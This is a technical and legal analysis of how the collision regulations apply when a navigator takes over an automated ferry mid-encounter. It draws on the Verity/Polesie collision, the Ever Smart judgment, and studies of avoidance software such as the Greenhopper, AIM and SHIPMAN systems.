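Rule 8(d) requires action that results in "passing at a safe distance". Unlike (a) and (b), this requirement has no exception for circumstances, although the safe distance depends on them.

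The judges' half-mile makes a poor alarm setting. At the German Bight traffic centre, which monitors shipping in the south-eastern North Sea, the display warned staff whenever vessels were predicted to pass within half a mile of each other. MAIB found that smaller vessels set off the alarm so often that staff muted the sound and relied on their experience. A ferry among summer yachts would have the same problem.

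The paragraph also requires the navigator to check carefully that the action is working until the other vessel is "finally past and clear". This largely determines when he may hand control back to the system. Suppose he takes over from a system that can cross the fjord but cannot avoid traffic, like the one planned for the first year at Lavik. He turns 40 degrees to starboard, sees that the ship will now pass clear, and re-engages the system. It steers the ferry back to its charted route, and so towards the ship he has just avoided. He should keep control until the ship has passed and the way back to the route is free of other vessels too.

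A system with its own avoidance function would be safer, but not safe enough for the navigator to return control to it early. It would have to assess the encounter afresh partway through and might choose a different manoeuvre from the navigator's, so the other ship would see the manoeuvre change a second time. Rule 8(d) applies to any avoiding action, so the navigator must also check the system's own turn if the system cannot verify that it is working.

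### Slowing down to gain time

Rule 8(e) is probably the most useful paragraph for a navigator who has just taken over and does not yet understand the situation. It requires a vessel to "slacken her speed or take all way off" by stopping or reversing her propulsion if necessary to avoid collision or "allow more time to assess the situation". A designer can apply the same paragraph by having the ferry slow down as the system calls the navigator, provided that slowing is safe at that moment.

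Slowing down isn't always safe. For example, a ferry making 9 knots may be 1.5 miles short of a ship's track while the ship, making 12 knots, is three miles from the same point. At these speeds, the ferry will cross the track with the ship still a mile away. If the ferry slows to 6 knots, both will arrive together after 15 minutes. If she stops, the ship will pass ahead of her. A moderate reduction may feel cautious, but here it creates a collision course. Slowing down can also be a legal problem, because a stand-on vessel must at first keep her speed as well as her course.

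Rule 8(b) applies to speed as much as to course, but other vessels notice a change of speed later than a change of course. An officer can see a turn in a ship's changing outline or lights, but has to measure a change of speed over several minutes. Large ships also respond slowly. *Polesie*, a loaded bulk carrier 190 metres long, needed 8 minutes 20 seconds and about 1.1 miles to stop. A ferry will stop much sooner, but its navigator should know its stopping time and distance before relying on slowing down.

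### The duty not to impede

Some rules require a vessel "not to impede" another's passage, which is a different duty from giving way. Rule 9 forbids a vessel to cross a narrow channel if she would impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside it. Under Rule 10, small craft and sailing vessels must not impede a power-driven vessel that is following a traffic lane. Rule 8(f) requires a vessel with this duty to take early action, when circumstances require, to leave enough sea room for the other's safe passage.

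For a ferry, this duty can arise before there is any risk of collision, and so before the usual CPA warning. A ferry's route might cross a dredged harbour channel while a deep-laden ship comes up the channel from her port side. If the ferry sets off and a risk of collision develops, Rule 15 requires the ship to give way. Software that only worked out which vessel gives way would conclude that the ferry could hold her course. But under Rule 9 the ferry should not have crossed in front of the ship, and under Rule 8(f) the new risk of collision does not relieve her of that duty. The best time for the navigator to intervene is before the ferry leaves the berth.

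Rule 8(f) also binds the vessel that others must not impede. If a small sailing boat impedes a ferry that is following a traffic lane, the boat is at fault, but the ferry "remains fully obliged" to comply with the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. The ferry's navigator could not justify ignoring those rules by citing the boat's duty not to impede.

### Good seamanship

Rule 8(a) requires regard for good seamanship and Rule 2(a) refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, but the COLREGs define neither term. MAIB takes the ordinary practice of seamen to mean what a suitably trained and experienced person should know. It covers professional judgement that no rule spells out, such as switching from autopilot to hand steering before a tight encounter, or starting a second steering motor so that the rudder moves faster. The company that ran *Polesie* put some of this judgement in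 the standing orders of its fleet-wide safety system. An officer in doubt about another ship's intentions was to call the master, preferably while that ship was still more than five miles away.

In collision cases, English judges sit with nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise them on what a careful officer would have done. The assessors are often Elder Brethren of Trinity House, England's lighthouse authority. Probably few if any of them have spent years supervising an automated ferry. Until someone has, a court will have to work out the standard of good seamanship from ordinary bridge practice, the system's approved limits and the company's own procedures.

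Good seamanship adds to the rules but does not replace them. In 2015 the container ship *Ever Smart*, leaving the channel at Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, collided with the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting to take a pilot. The Admiralty Court held that the crossing rule, Rule 15, did not apply and judged the tanker's conduct by good seamanship. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the rule did apply. An avoidance system, or a navigator who has just taken over from one, cannot set aside Rule 15 on grounds of seamanship alone.

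The judge criticised the master of *MSC Apollo* for using the radio to seek agreement to a pass that the rules did not allow. MAIB thought an early call between *Verity* and *Polesie* would have helped, although British guidance discourages relying on radio to avoid collisions. These two positions are consistent if officers use the radio only to confirm that each vessel will do what the rules already require, but a navigator who has taken over late has little time to make such a call.

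Good seamanship very probably includes knowing when to distrust the system. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, and a seaman who ignored a compass he knew to be faulty would be praised. A navigator has grounds for distrust that he could explain to an assessor if he can see a kayak that is missing from the display, or if the predicted passing distance jumps about while both vessels hold a steady course.

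This does not justify taking over whenever the system does something he would have done differently. Needless takeovers produce the small, contradictory turns that Rule 8(b) discourages, and the software's choice may be the more ordinary one. Robosys Automation, which sells such software, compared the courses it chose with those chosen by people on a bridge simulator. The company told the trade publication Marine Link that the software's choices fell in the middle and the human ones were more extreme (Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026)). This is a seller's account and gives no numbers. It also concerns situations that the software assessed correctly, whereas distrust matters in those it has assessed wrongly.

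Reasonable distrust of an automated system depends on somebody paying attention. Marine Link quotes MAIB's annual report of July 2025, which found that people make poor monitors and will find something else to do if they have too little to occupy them. The article also cites Kalevi Tervo, who develops ship automation at the equipment maker ABB. He thinks an electronic look-out is most useful when little is changing, such as in good weather on the open sea. A 20-minute crossing of a busy fjord is close to the opposite, and it is also where a navigator would most often have reason to doubt the system.

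### The collision of *Verity* and *Polesie*

At 0455 on 24 October 2023, *Polesie* ran into the cargo ship *Verity* in the German Bight, in the south-eastern North Sea. *Verity*, 91 metres long and loaded with steel coils, sank within about five minutes, and five of her seven crew died. It was dark, but visibility was generally good, traffic was light, and MAIB found both ships' speeds safe. Neither ship had an automated avoidance system, but both officers of the watch appear to have been changing course in small steps on the autopilot, roughly as a navigator would adjust an automated ferry's course.

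*Verity* was heading north-north-west at about 8 knots and *Polesie* almost due west at 11, so *Verity* had *Polesie* on her starboard side and had to give way. Both ships were broadcasting their position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS). Counted back from the impact, the encounter went like this:

| Minutes before impact | Distance apart | What happened |
|---|---|---|
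| 45 | 6.4 miles | *Verity* shows on *Polesie*'s radar and AIS, with a predicted CPA of 0.15 miles |
| 9 | 1.95 miles | *Polesie* has missed a planned turn to port; neither ship has acted |
| 7 | 1.5 miles | *Polesie* begins to turn to port in small steps |
| 5 | 1.3 miles | The German Bight traffic centre calls *Verity* and asks what she intends |
| 3 | 0.9 miles | *Verity* begins to turn slowly to starboard |
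| 1 | 0.4 miles | *Polesie*, by now turning further to port, puts her rudder hard to starboard |

Both ships acted late under Rule 8(a). At 0446 the instruments on *Polesie* showed just over 12 minutes to the closest point of approach, and the courts would have expected *Verity* to act by then. The impact came sooner than predicted because both ships then turned. *Verity* held on for another six minutes. Her sister ship could turn through 90 degrees in 56 seconds at half speed, and stop from 10 knots in just over two minutes. *Verity* could therefore still have avoided *Polesie* by her own action at 0446 and for some time afterwards. But she could no longer show *Polesie* early what she meant to do, and the next few minutes went wrong for that reason.

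*Verity*'s chief officer told the traffic centre that he would keep his course and speed. He seems to have expected *Polesie* to follow her traffic lane, turn to port and pass behind him, but he died in the accident and *Verity* carried no voyage data recorder, so nobody can be sure how he saw the situation. MAIB calculates that even if *Polesie* had turned on time, *Verity* would have crossed only 0.7 miles ahead of her, less than the mile that the judges expect. Software that assumed a ship would follow her lane or her usual route would make the same mistake.

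*Polesie*'s chief officer broke Rule 8(b) in a way that a supervisor of automation should recognise. He made nine almost continuous adjustments to the autopilot in just over a minute, totalling 28 degrees to port. A minute later he changed the setting again and stopped the turn short. The assistant at the traffic centre probably did not notice that the ship had turned. MAIB adds that steering in increments makes an officer concentrate on the next correction, which probably distracted both officers from checking whether their turns were working.

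Under Rule 8(d), each officer should have checked how closely his action would take him past the other ship. From the time *Verity* entered the traffic scheme until the collision, the predicted closest point of approach (CPA) was never more than about half a mile. *Polesie*'s chief officer first selected *Verity* on his radar less than three minutes before the impact, when the ships were 0.83 miles apart. No CPA alarm was on. Rule 8(e) allowed *Verity* to slow down instead of turning, which MAIB lists among her options. *Polesie* reduced engine speed only after the impact. As for Rule 8(c), there was room to turn, although the passenger ship *Iona*, a little over a mile behind *Polesie*, may have made a turn to starboard less attractive to *Verity*'s officer. Andrew Moll, the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents, called the loss "wholly avoidable" in MAIB's *Polesie/Verity report published*.

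Two and a half minutes before the impact, *Polesie*'s chief officer had begun a further turn to port. A supervisor at the traffic centre saw the turn and urgently told him to come to starboard instead, which he did. According to MAIB's reconstruction, the ships would have missed by little more than 0.04 miles, or 75 metres, if he had kept turning to port. The German waterways authority concluded instead that *Polesie* could have prevented the collision with a last-second turn to starboard. MAIB's account is better supported because it follows both tracks second by second. The turn to port would therefore probably have carried her clear, but 75 metres is too small a margin to be sure of that for a ship 190 metres long.

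Both reviews found that the supervisor saw *Polesie* turning. Neither found that he knew *Verity*'s own turn was slowing, which made the port turn more likely to work. MAIB notes that a change of course takes time to show on a screen ashore, and that the person watching needs time to understand it. An operator in a remote operation centre who took over a ferry in the middle of an avoiding turn would face the same delay while also controlling the rudder.

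## Taking over as the give-way vessel and as the stand-on vessel

When a navigator takes control in the middle of an encounter, the ferry keeps the role she had. If she is the give-way vessel, he must act, and the later he starts, the fewer manoeuvres will still satisfy the rules. If she is the stand-on vessel, an immediate turn may break the rules, because the officer on the other ship is planning around the ferry's present course and speed. The navigator has to know her role before he manoeuvres. In fog she has neither role. English judges have disagreed about which role a ship had near a harbour entrance.

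### When the ferry must give way

Rule 16 requires a give-way vessel, so far as possible, to "take early and substantial action to keep well clear". The rule applies to a ferry that has a motor vessel crossing from starboard, is overtaking another vessel, or meets a sailing yacht on either side. Briggs and Hamblen (2021), in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)*, the UK Supreme Court's judgment on the collision of *Ever Smart* and *Alexandra 1*, recognised only two limits on this duty. A vessel need not do the impossible, and Rule 2(b) lets her depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A late call to take over from an automated system falls within neither limit.

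In the earlier example, a ferry heading north at 9 knots must give way to a ship heading west at 12. The ferry will pass half a mile clear if she turns 60 degrees to starboard at least five minutes before the expected collision. After that, a right-angle turn or a dead stop will still leave half a mile until about 3 minutes 20 seconds before, when the vessels are 0.8 miles apart. A navigator who takes over later than that can probably still prevent a collision, but the action would hardly count as early.

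He needs to check whether there is room behind the ship, since another may be following her, and whether she has already begun to turn. Her officer may have turned to starboard because the ferry had not given way, as Rule 17 allows. The ferry's own turn to starboard still works in that case. If the ferry turns 60 degrees four minutes before the collision would happen, she passes 0.4 miles from a ship that keeps her course and speed, and nearly 0.8 miles from one that turns 45 degrees to starboard at the same moment.

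Speeding up to cross first would be a bad first action, because under Rule 15 the ferry must avoid crossing ahead of the ship if she can. A modest turn to port would also tend to take her ahead of the ship. At four minutes, a 30-degree turn to port would take her across the ship's bow at a distance of only 0.16 miles.

### When the ferry must hold on

Rule 17 first requires the stand-on vessel to keep her course and speed. She may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The permission to act before that point was new in 1972. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told American mariners that the new rules would let a stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than the old ones did.

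The stand-on vessel's duty to keep her course and speed allows some changes to both. Briggs and Hamblen cite *The Roanoke* (1908), in which a ship that slowed to pick up a pilot had still kept her speed in the legal sense. The stand-on vessel must follow the course she would take for her purpose at the time, as long as that purpose is reasonably apparent to the other vessel. A ferry that slows at the usual place off her berth is therefore probably keeping her speed. A ferry that slows in mid-fjord because a navigator has just taken over and wants time to think is not keeping hers, even though Rule 8(e) recommends slowing to gain time to assess the situation.

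Suppose the ferry is again heading north at 9 knots, but the ship now approaches from the ferry's port side, heading east at 12 knots towards the head of the fjord. The ship must give way. It stays 53 degrees off the ferry's port bow, and the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a mile each minute.

Eight minutes before impact, the ferry and the ship are two miles apart, and the ferry must keep her course and speed. A navigator who takes over now has to confirm that the ferry is the stand-on vessel. The other ship must be in sight by eye, and must not be fishing, under sail, or showing the signals of a vessel that cannot manoeuvre normally, since any of these would put the duty to give way on the ferry. The navigator should also find out whether the system has already changed course or speed, because undoing that change would be a second alteration for the ship's officer to interpret.

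Slowing down as a precaution would be the wrong first move for the ferry. If the ship is about to turn 30 degrees to starboard and pass behind the ferry, it will clear the ferry by 0.63 miles, but by only 0.42 miles if the ferry slows to 6 knots at the same moment.

At six minutes, they are a mile and a half apart and the ship has done nothing. A 30-degree turn would no longer give her half a mile of clearance, and by four minutes she would need to turn about 50 degrees to get it. The ferry's permission to act begins somewhere around here, but Rule 17 gives no time or distance. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) criticizes the rules for lacking measurable quantities, but avoids this problem by studying only encounters in which the software's own ship gives way. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and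 13-17* (2019) enforces the stand-on vessel's duty to keep its course and speed, so any later action has to come from another layer of the system or from a person.

To use the permission, the navigator needs evidence that the other ship is not acting. The Supreme Court's nautical assessors confirmed that changes in another vessel's heading can be hard to see, particularly at night, while a change in its bearing shows up readily on a compass or radar. But showing that a bearing is steady takes several observations. A navigator who took over 20 seconds ago has none to rely on unless the system can show him its own from the last few minutes.

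He can sound the whistle without altering course. Rule 34(d) requires at least five short, rapid blasts from a vessel in doubt about whether another is doing enough to avoid collision. The ship's officer then knows that somebody on the ferry has noticed, and can still give way as he should have done already.

If the ship still does not respond, the ferry has these options four minutes before impact. The calculation treats both vessels as points and ignores the time they need to turn or stop.

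| What the ferry does | Closest distance if the ship holds on | Closest distance if the ship turns 45 degrees to starboard at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on | collision | 0.46 miles |
| Stops | 0.60 miles | 0.14 miles |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 0.16 miles | 0.63 miles |
| Turns 90 degrees to starboard | 0.60 miles | 0.83 miles |
| Turns 60 degrees to port | 0.41 miles | 0.03 miles |

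A turn to port takes the ferry behind the ship and clears her by 0.41 miles if she carries on. But if the ship's officer belatedly gives way as required, the two turns cancel out and the vessels pass 55 metres apart, less than half the ferry's length. Under Rule 17(c), a motor vessel that acts under the permission must therefore not turn to port for another on her own port side, if circumstances allow. *Polesie* was in this position when she turned to port.

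Turning only 30 degrees to starboard is also a mistake, because it carries the ferry across the ship's bow. The ferry has to turn far enough to run alongside or away from the ship. If she turned 90 degrees, the ship would take 16 minutes to draw level. The ferry would by then be 2.4 miles off her route, so the navigator would also want to slow down after turning.

Rule 17(b) requires the ferry to take whatever action "will best aid to avoid collision" once the ship can no longer avoid one by her own action alone. If the ship needs a minute and a half to turn clear, this happens when she is about 700 metres away and the ferry is about 400 metres short of the point where their tracks cross. If the ferry can stop within those 400 metres, the ship will pass ahead of her.

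The bar on turning to port no longer formally applies, but the danger it guards against remains. The navigator has to see which way the ship's bow is swinging and avoid turning the ferry into the same water. Keeping course and speed because the ferry is the stand-on vessel would now be a breach of the rules.

The navigator will not normally know that the other ship needs a minute and a half to avoid a collision by her own action. A large tanker needs much longer than a small cargo ship like *Verity*, so the moment when he must act differs with every ship, and the display does not show it. He would do well to act as soon as the rules allow. In this encounter, that gives him roughly two and a half minutes between the time when the ship is plainly failing to act and the time when she can no longer avoid a collision by herself.

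Under Rule 17(d), the give-way vessel must still keep clear even when the stand-on vessel may or must act. If the ship fails to do so and hits the ferry, the ferry's owner may therefore recover damages from the ship's owner.

### Fog

Rule 19 does not make either vessel the stand-on vessel. If fog hid the inbound ship in the example above, a system or a navigator who held course and speed, relying on the ship to give way, would be following a rule that no longer applied.

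The navigator should, as far as possible, avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of the ferry's beam, unless the ferry is overtaking her, and avoid turning towards a vessel that is abeam or behind the beam. He can turn to starboard for a ship on the port bow, but that turn is wrong if another ship is coming up from behind the starboard beam. He therefore needs to know the bearing of every nearby radar contact before he turns, not only the one that set off the alarm.

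In restricted visibility, Rule 19 often requires a ferry to slow down, which is a doubtful move for a stand-on vessel in clear weather. If the ferry hears a fog signal that seems to come from forward of her beam, or cannot avoid a close-quarters situation with a vessel there, she must reduce to the lowest speed at which she can still steer, and stop if necessary. This does not apply if she has already established that there is no risk of collision. Her engines must be ready for immediate manoeuvre throughout. An operator ashore can respond to a fog signal as the rule requires only if the ferry's microphones pick it up and give him some idea of its direction.

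The rules that apply can also change in the middle of an encounter. If the inbound ship emerges from the fog half a mile away, the two vessels are in sight of one another with two minutes left, and the crossing rule applies. The ferry is now nominally the stand-on vessel, but the ship may already be unable to avoid a collision by its own action alone, so going back to holding course and speed could cause one. A navigator who had begun to stop under Rule 19 should usually carry on stopping.

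### Several vessels at once

The steering rules describe two vessels at a time, and a ferry can be the stand-on vessel for one ship and the give-way vessel for another. Suppose the example also includes an outbound ship, heading west at 12 knots on a track 0.3 miles north of the inbound ship's. When the inbound ship is four minutes from the ferry, the outbound ship is six minutes away on the starboard side. The ferry must keep its course and speed for the inbound ship and keep clear of the outbound one.

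If she turns 60 degrees to starboard, she clears the outbound ship by 0.6 miles but crosses the inbound ship's bow at 0.17 miles. If she stops, the inbound ship passes 0.6 miles ahead and the outbound ship 0.9 miles ahead, provided that the inbound ship does not turn at the same time to pass behind the ferry.

Briggs and Hamblen held that the stand-on vessel's duty to keep course and speed allows for her other obligations, such as avoiding a third vessel, while the give-way vessel's duty to keep clear stays in full force. The ferry could therefore stop for the outbound ship without losing her stand-on status towards the inbound one. Here too, the reason has to be reasonably apparent from the inbound ship's bridge. The officer there can probably see the outbound ship and guess why the ferry is stopping, but he would be less likely to guess if the ferry were stopping for a kayak.

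After a takeover, the navigator risks dealing with the vessel that triggered the alarm and overlooking the next one. *Ever Smart*'s radar plotting aid was tracking the pilot's launch, rather than the tanker ahead of her, until the collision. A navigator called about one ship should check that his chosen turn is safe for every vessel nearby. A display that shows the predicted passing distance to each of them for a trial manoeuvre would save him much of that work.

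### Small craft

It can be hard to tell whether the ferry or a small boat must give way. The ferry must keep clear of a yacht under sail, but a yacht with her engine running counts as a motor vessel even if her sails are up. She should then hoist a black cone, but a navigator who has just taken over may not see one, and may not be able to tell from its absence whether the engine is off. If the yacht is crossing from the ferry's port side, the ferry must give way if the yacht is only sailing, and hold its course and speed if her engine is running.

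When a ferry meets a kayak or rowing boat in open water, the steering rules do not assign give-way and stand-on roles unless one vessel is overtaking the other. Rule 15 covers only motor vessels, and Rule 18 does not mention vessels under oars or paddles. The navigator therefore has to rely on good seamanship, which for a 120-metre ferry means keeping clear.

The Supreme Court noted that the rules have to work for amateurs as well as professionals, and for boats without radar or AIS. It gave the example of a yacht under power with an inattentive helmsman, whose wandering course does not release anyone from the crossing rules. But not every amateur knows those rules. One skipper may expect the ferry to give way because it is larger and has professionals on board. Another may turn out of the ferry's way when he should have kept his course and speed. If the ferry then gives way as well, both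 vessels may turn towards the same gap.

When the ferry is the stand-on vessel and the other vessel is a small motorboat, it makes little sense to wait until Rule 17(b) requires the ferry to act. That happens only once the motorboat can no longer prevent a collision by herself, and because she can turn almost on the spot, she will then be a few boat lengths away. At that distance a ferry making 9 knots, which takes 26 seconds to travel her own length, can do almost nothing. If the motorboat keeps coming, the navigator should sound five blasts and act, as Rule 17 permits, while a moderate manoeuvre still works.

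He also has to expect the boat's course to change. In *The Taunton* (1928), an English court held that an old sailing ketch had kept her course even though she repeatedly altered her heading to counter a cross-current. A yacht tacking up the fjord might well have the same defence if her purpose is plain. A ferry that must give way to her should leave room for the next tack.

### Narrow channels and *The Ever Smart*

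Rule 9(a) requires a vessel following a narrow channel to keep as near to its starboard edge as is safe and practicable. Sailing vessels and vessels under 20 metres must not impede a vessel that can navigate safely only inside the channel, and fishing vessels must not impede any other vessel navigating there. The COLREGs do not define "narrow". The dredged channel at Jebel Ali is just under 370 metres wide, and in a 1907 case the half-mile gap between two breakwaters at Cherbourg also counted as a narrow channel.

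When two vessels follow a channel in opposite directions, the crossing rule does not apply, even at a bend where each appears to be crossing the other's bow. A navigator who takes over just before a bend may see a ship on his starboard bow and conclude that he must give way. If both vessels are following the channel, he should stay on his own side, and the ship will pass down his port side once both have rounded the bend. If the ferry is crossing the channel from bank to bank, the crossing rule does apply, and Rule 9(d) also forbids the ferry to impede ships that cannot leave the channel.

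Near the entrance, these two sets of rules conflict, as they did when *Ever Smart* came out of the channel at Jebel Ali towards the waiting *Alexandra 1*. The ships were in sight of each other for about 23 minutes on a steady bearing. *Alexandra 1* had the container ship on her starboard side, so under the crossing rule she had to keep clear. Mr Justice Teare and the Court of Appeal held that the rule did not apply because *Alexandra 1* was preparing to enter the channel. They also held that she was not on a steady course, as she was moving at about 2 knots and her direction over the ground varied between 81 and 127 degrees.

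The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. Two vessels approaching each other on a steady bearing are crossing, even if one or both are on an erratic course. *The Alcoa Rambler* (1949) remains an exception because anchored ships had hidden one vessel from the other until less than two minutes before the collision, so nobody could take bearings. The owner of an automated ferry probably could not use that exception if the navigator was called late, since the other ship was visible all along and the system may have been tracking her for ten minutes.

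As for the entrance, the court decided which rules apply between a vessel coming out of a channel and one outside it by looking at what the latter is visibly doing:

| The vessel outside the channel | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Is passing the entrance on her way elsewhere | Crossing rules |
| Is waiting to go in, but still moving | Crossing rules |
| Is on her final approach, adjusting her course to arrive on her starboard side of the channel | Narrow channel rule: each keeps to her own starboard side |

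The judges wanted a test that people on both vessels could apply by watching, since an officer can see another ship line up for an entrance but not her crew's intention to do so.

Tatham, in *Grappling with IMO's COLREGs and vessels crossing at channel entrances*, imagines a tug leaving a channel at 8 knots. A slow vessel to starboard, on a steady bearing, is about to pick up a pilot and will have to cross the entrance before turning in. The Supreme Court had considered much the same situation and found that the crossing rules must apply, so the outbound vessel has to give way. That duty ends once the slow vessel has turned and is lining up for her side of the channel.

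If a ferry were in the tug's place and its navigator took over halfway through, the other vessel's intentions would be hard to judge quickly. At 2 knots it moves only about 60 metres a minute, and *Alexandra 1*'s heading wandered through 28 degrees while she waited. The navigator would need to watch for several minutes to tell whether a ten-degree swing towards the entrance was the start of a final approach, which affects the ferry's duty, or just the current.

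He may also misunderstand what he hears on the radio. *Alexandra 1*'s master overheard port control telling a tug to pass a mile astern of his ship, thought the instruction was for *Ever Smart*, and so did not turn towards his own side of the channel.

Under the judgment, the crossing rules apply to vessels on a steady bearing unless there is a compelling need to displace them, so a navigator in doubt should assume that they apply until he sees the other vessel line up. In Tatham's case he can slow down and stay on the starboard side of the channel, which satisfies the narrow channel rule and, if he slows early enough, the duty to give way. Like *Alexandra 1*, a ferry waiting outside for her berth to clear may have to keep clear of a ship coming out as long as she is moving, and a navigator who takes over there should not assume that other vessels will keep clear of her.

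The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Collision regulations* uses the case to point out the time pressure on watchkeepers and asks whether artificial intelligence would decide any better. But the officers of *Ever Smart* had 23 minutes, and their main failure was not looking. When the Admiralty Court reapportioned the blame between *Ever Smart* and *Alexandra 1* in 2022, it changed the split only from 80:20 to 70:30, according to egalegal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* (2022). The change was worth about $1.2 million of the agreed losses of about $11.8 million.

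Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the Supreme Court's judgment to become the leading authority and to be influential outside England. The judgment does not bind Norwegian or Japanese courts, so a ferry company in either country should find out how its own courts treat a ship waiting at a harbour entrance before writing the rule into its procedures.

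## How the system applies the rules and when it calls for help

A navigator who can't tell whether a ship is lining up for a channel can watch it for a few more minutes. An avoidance system must assign the ship a role under the collision rules each time it runs its calculation, which may be every few seconds. Developers have therefore replaced phrases in the rules such as "ample time" with numbers. These numbers determine when and which way the ferry turns, and which encounters the software cannot solve and must pass to the navigator.

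### From detection to a new course

The *Greenhopper* is a 12.2-metre electric catamaran built to cross 600 metres of the Limfjord at Aalborg, in Denmark. Enevoldsen, Blanke and Galeazzi (2023), in *Autonomy for Ferries and Harbour Buses*, describe how its software gets from a sensor reading to a new course:

1. The ferry has twelve cameras (eight of them infrared), five radars, two laser scanners and an AIS unit. One program combines their readings into a single list of vessels and obstacles.
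2. A second program checks each vessel's CPA and TCPA. If the CPA is below a set limit, the program waits until the TCPA falls below another limit and then passes the encounter on.
3. The software classifies the encounter as overtaking, head-on or crossing, and works out whether the ferry must give way.
4. It predicts where the other vessel will go. For now, it simply extends her present course and speed in a straight line.
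5. A planner lays a grid of possible waypoints between the ferry and the far quay and calculates when she would reach each one. It discards every leg that would take her aground, into a buoy, or into a zone around another vessel at that moment. The zone has a different shape for each rule, so that a manoeuvre that breaks the rule runs into it.
6. The ferry follows the best remaining route. The planner can start again from wherever she is when the situation changes.

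If no route remains, a supervising program calls the remote operation centre or stops the ferry and signals an emergency. The paper demonstrates all this with simulated sensor readings for one crossing with two vessels to starboard.

The size of the zone depends on the other vessel's length, which is often unavailable because small craft need not carry AIS. The software then assumes 25 metres. The developers consider this ample because the ferry can stop in about 17.5 metres from 3 knots. A 120-metre ferry at 9 knots would need a much larger figure.

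Errors in the first two steps carry through to the rest. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) point out in *COLREG 2*, a report for the Swedish shipping research programme Lighthouse, that the performance standard for radar plotting accepts an error of 0.3 miles in the closest point of approach, at 95% probability. A ship shown passing 0.5 miles off may pass at 0.2 miles, and the error grows while either vessel is turning. AIS reports also lag behind a vessel that is changing course.

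Weber and colleagues add that the rules depend on a ship's heading and its speed through the water, while much software uses its track over the ground, which differs in a current. Suppose a ferry heads due north at 9 knots and a ship heads due south at 12, straight towards it, while a 2-knot current carries both east. The headings are exactly opposite, so Rule 14 requires both vessels to turn to starboard. Over the ground, the ferry moves 12.5 degrees east of north and the ship 9.5 degrees east of south. Software that used these tracks could place the ship on the ferry's port bow, classify the encounter as a crossing and hold the ferry's course.

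### A layered design from 2019

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17*, by Eriksen, Bitar, Breivik and Lekkas of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides collision avoidance among three programs. They designed the system for the *Telemetron*, a small outboard craft with a top speed of about 35 knots, and tested it in simulation.

The top layer can plan an energy-saving track around land before departure. Once a minute, the middle layer looks six minutes ahead, determines which rule applies to each vessel and adjusts the track. Every five seconds, the bottom layer generates a set of manoeuvres that the boat can physically perform, scores them and picks the best.

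The middle layer gives each vessel one of six labels: safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. A vessel stays "safe" until her CPA is under 900 metres and her TCPA is no more than 270 seconds. Her bearing and course then determine the label. Court decisions suggest that two courses within about 6 degrees of opposite count as head-on. The software uses 22.5 degrees so that small errors don't change the label, but this means it will treat some crossings as head-on meetings.

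The label lasts until the predicted passing distance reaches 2,000 metres or the vessel has passed. If the limits for applying and removing a label were the same, a vessel near the limit would keep gaining and losing it. The wide gap between the limits also helps with Rule 8(d), because the software keeps treating the encounter as head-on until the other vessel is past.

Each label changes how the middle layer scores a route. For a give-way encounter, it penalises routes that pass ahead of the other vessel. For a stand-on encounter, it penalises any change of course or speed and stops treating the other vessel as an obstacle. Only the bottom layer then keeps the vessels apart, and it acts when the other vessel comes inside the layer's own, smaller safety margin. The two stages of Rule 17, first holding on and later acting, thus become two programs with different margins. But the software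 never has to determine whether the other vessel is failing to give way, which is Rule 17's condition for acting early.

In one simulation, a vessel crossing from port ignored her duty to give way. The bottom layer turned the boat to port and the two passed 186 metres apart. Eriksen and colleagues say that Rule 17 advises this turn, although earlier in the paper they correctly say that a stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port in a crossing. The turn avoided a collision only because the other vessel carried straight on, and a test that checks only for collisions would not catch the mistake.

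The settings would not suit a large ferry. Because the middle layer runs once a minute, a vessel can cross the 270-second limit just after one run and go unlabelled until the next, with only three and a half minutes left. In the earlier example of a ferry giving way at 9 knots, almost nothing except a right-angle turn or a full stop would then keep the vessels half a mile apart. A 35-knot boat that turns in seconds can safely wait that long.

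There were no collisions in the three simulated scenarios, but the software had exact information about every other vessel. The closest pass, at 107 metres, came when a vessel on a parallel course suddenly turned across the boat's bow. In another scenario, the boat gave way to two ships with a gradual turn. Eriksen and colleagues conceded that a clear change of course would have been better and attributed the gradual turn to tuning. Rule 8(b) requires a clear change, and the software already had a penalty meant to produce one.

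### The Lighthouse simulations

Weber and colleagues tested the effects of changing the settings. They mostly used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a program that the equipment maker Wärtsilä was developing to suggest manoeuvres to officers on a bridge. Normally an officer has to accept each suggestion, but the researchers switched on automatic acceptance in a ship simulator, so up to three ships steered themselves. In some runs they added SHIPMAN, a simpler program from the Swedish company SEAMADE.

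The two programs and the 2019 design translate the same phrases of Rule 8 quite differently. The SHIPMAN figures here are for a container ship 169 metres long and 27 metres wide, one of the ships tested.

| Program | "Ample time" | "Safe distance" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 layered design | 4.5 minutes before the CPA | Outside an oval reaching 0.32 miles ahead and astern of the other vessel and 0.12 miles to each side |
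| AIM, usual settings | 12 minutes before the CPA | Outside an oval reaching 0.37 miles ahead of the container ship, 0.27 to starboard, 0.18 to port and 0.09 astern |
| SHIPMAN | 30 ship lengths (2.7 miles) when crossing | 5 ship lengths (0.46 miles) behind a crossing vessel |

In the two-ship crossings, a container ship making 20 knots had to give way to a tanker making 14.5. AIM began turning the container ship when the two were 4.8 miles apart. At SHIPMAN's setting, the same ship would hold its course until they were 2.7 miles apart, about six and a half minutes before a collision if the courses crossed at right angles. Until then, it would appear to the tanker's officer, or her software, to be doing nothing to give way.

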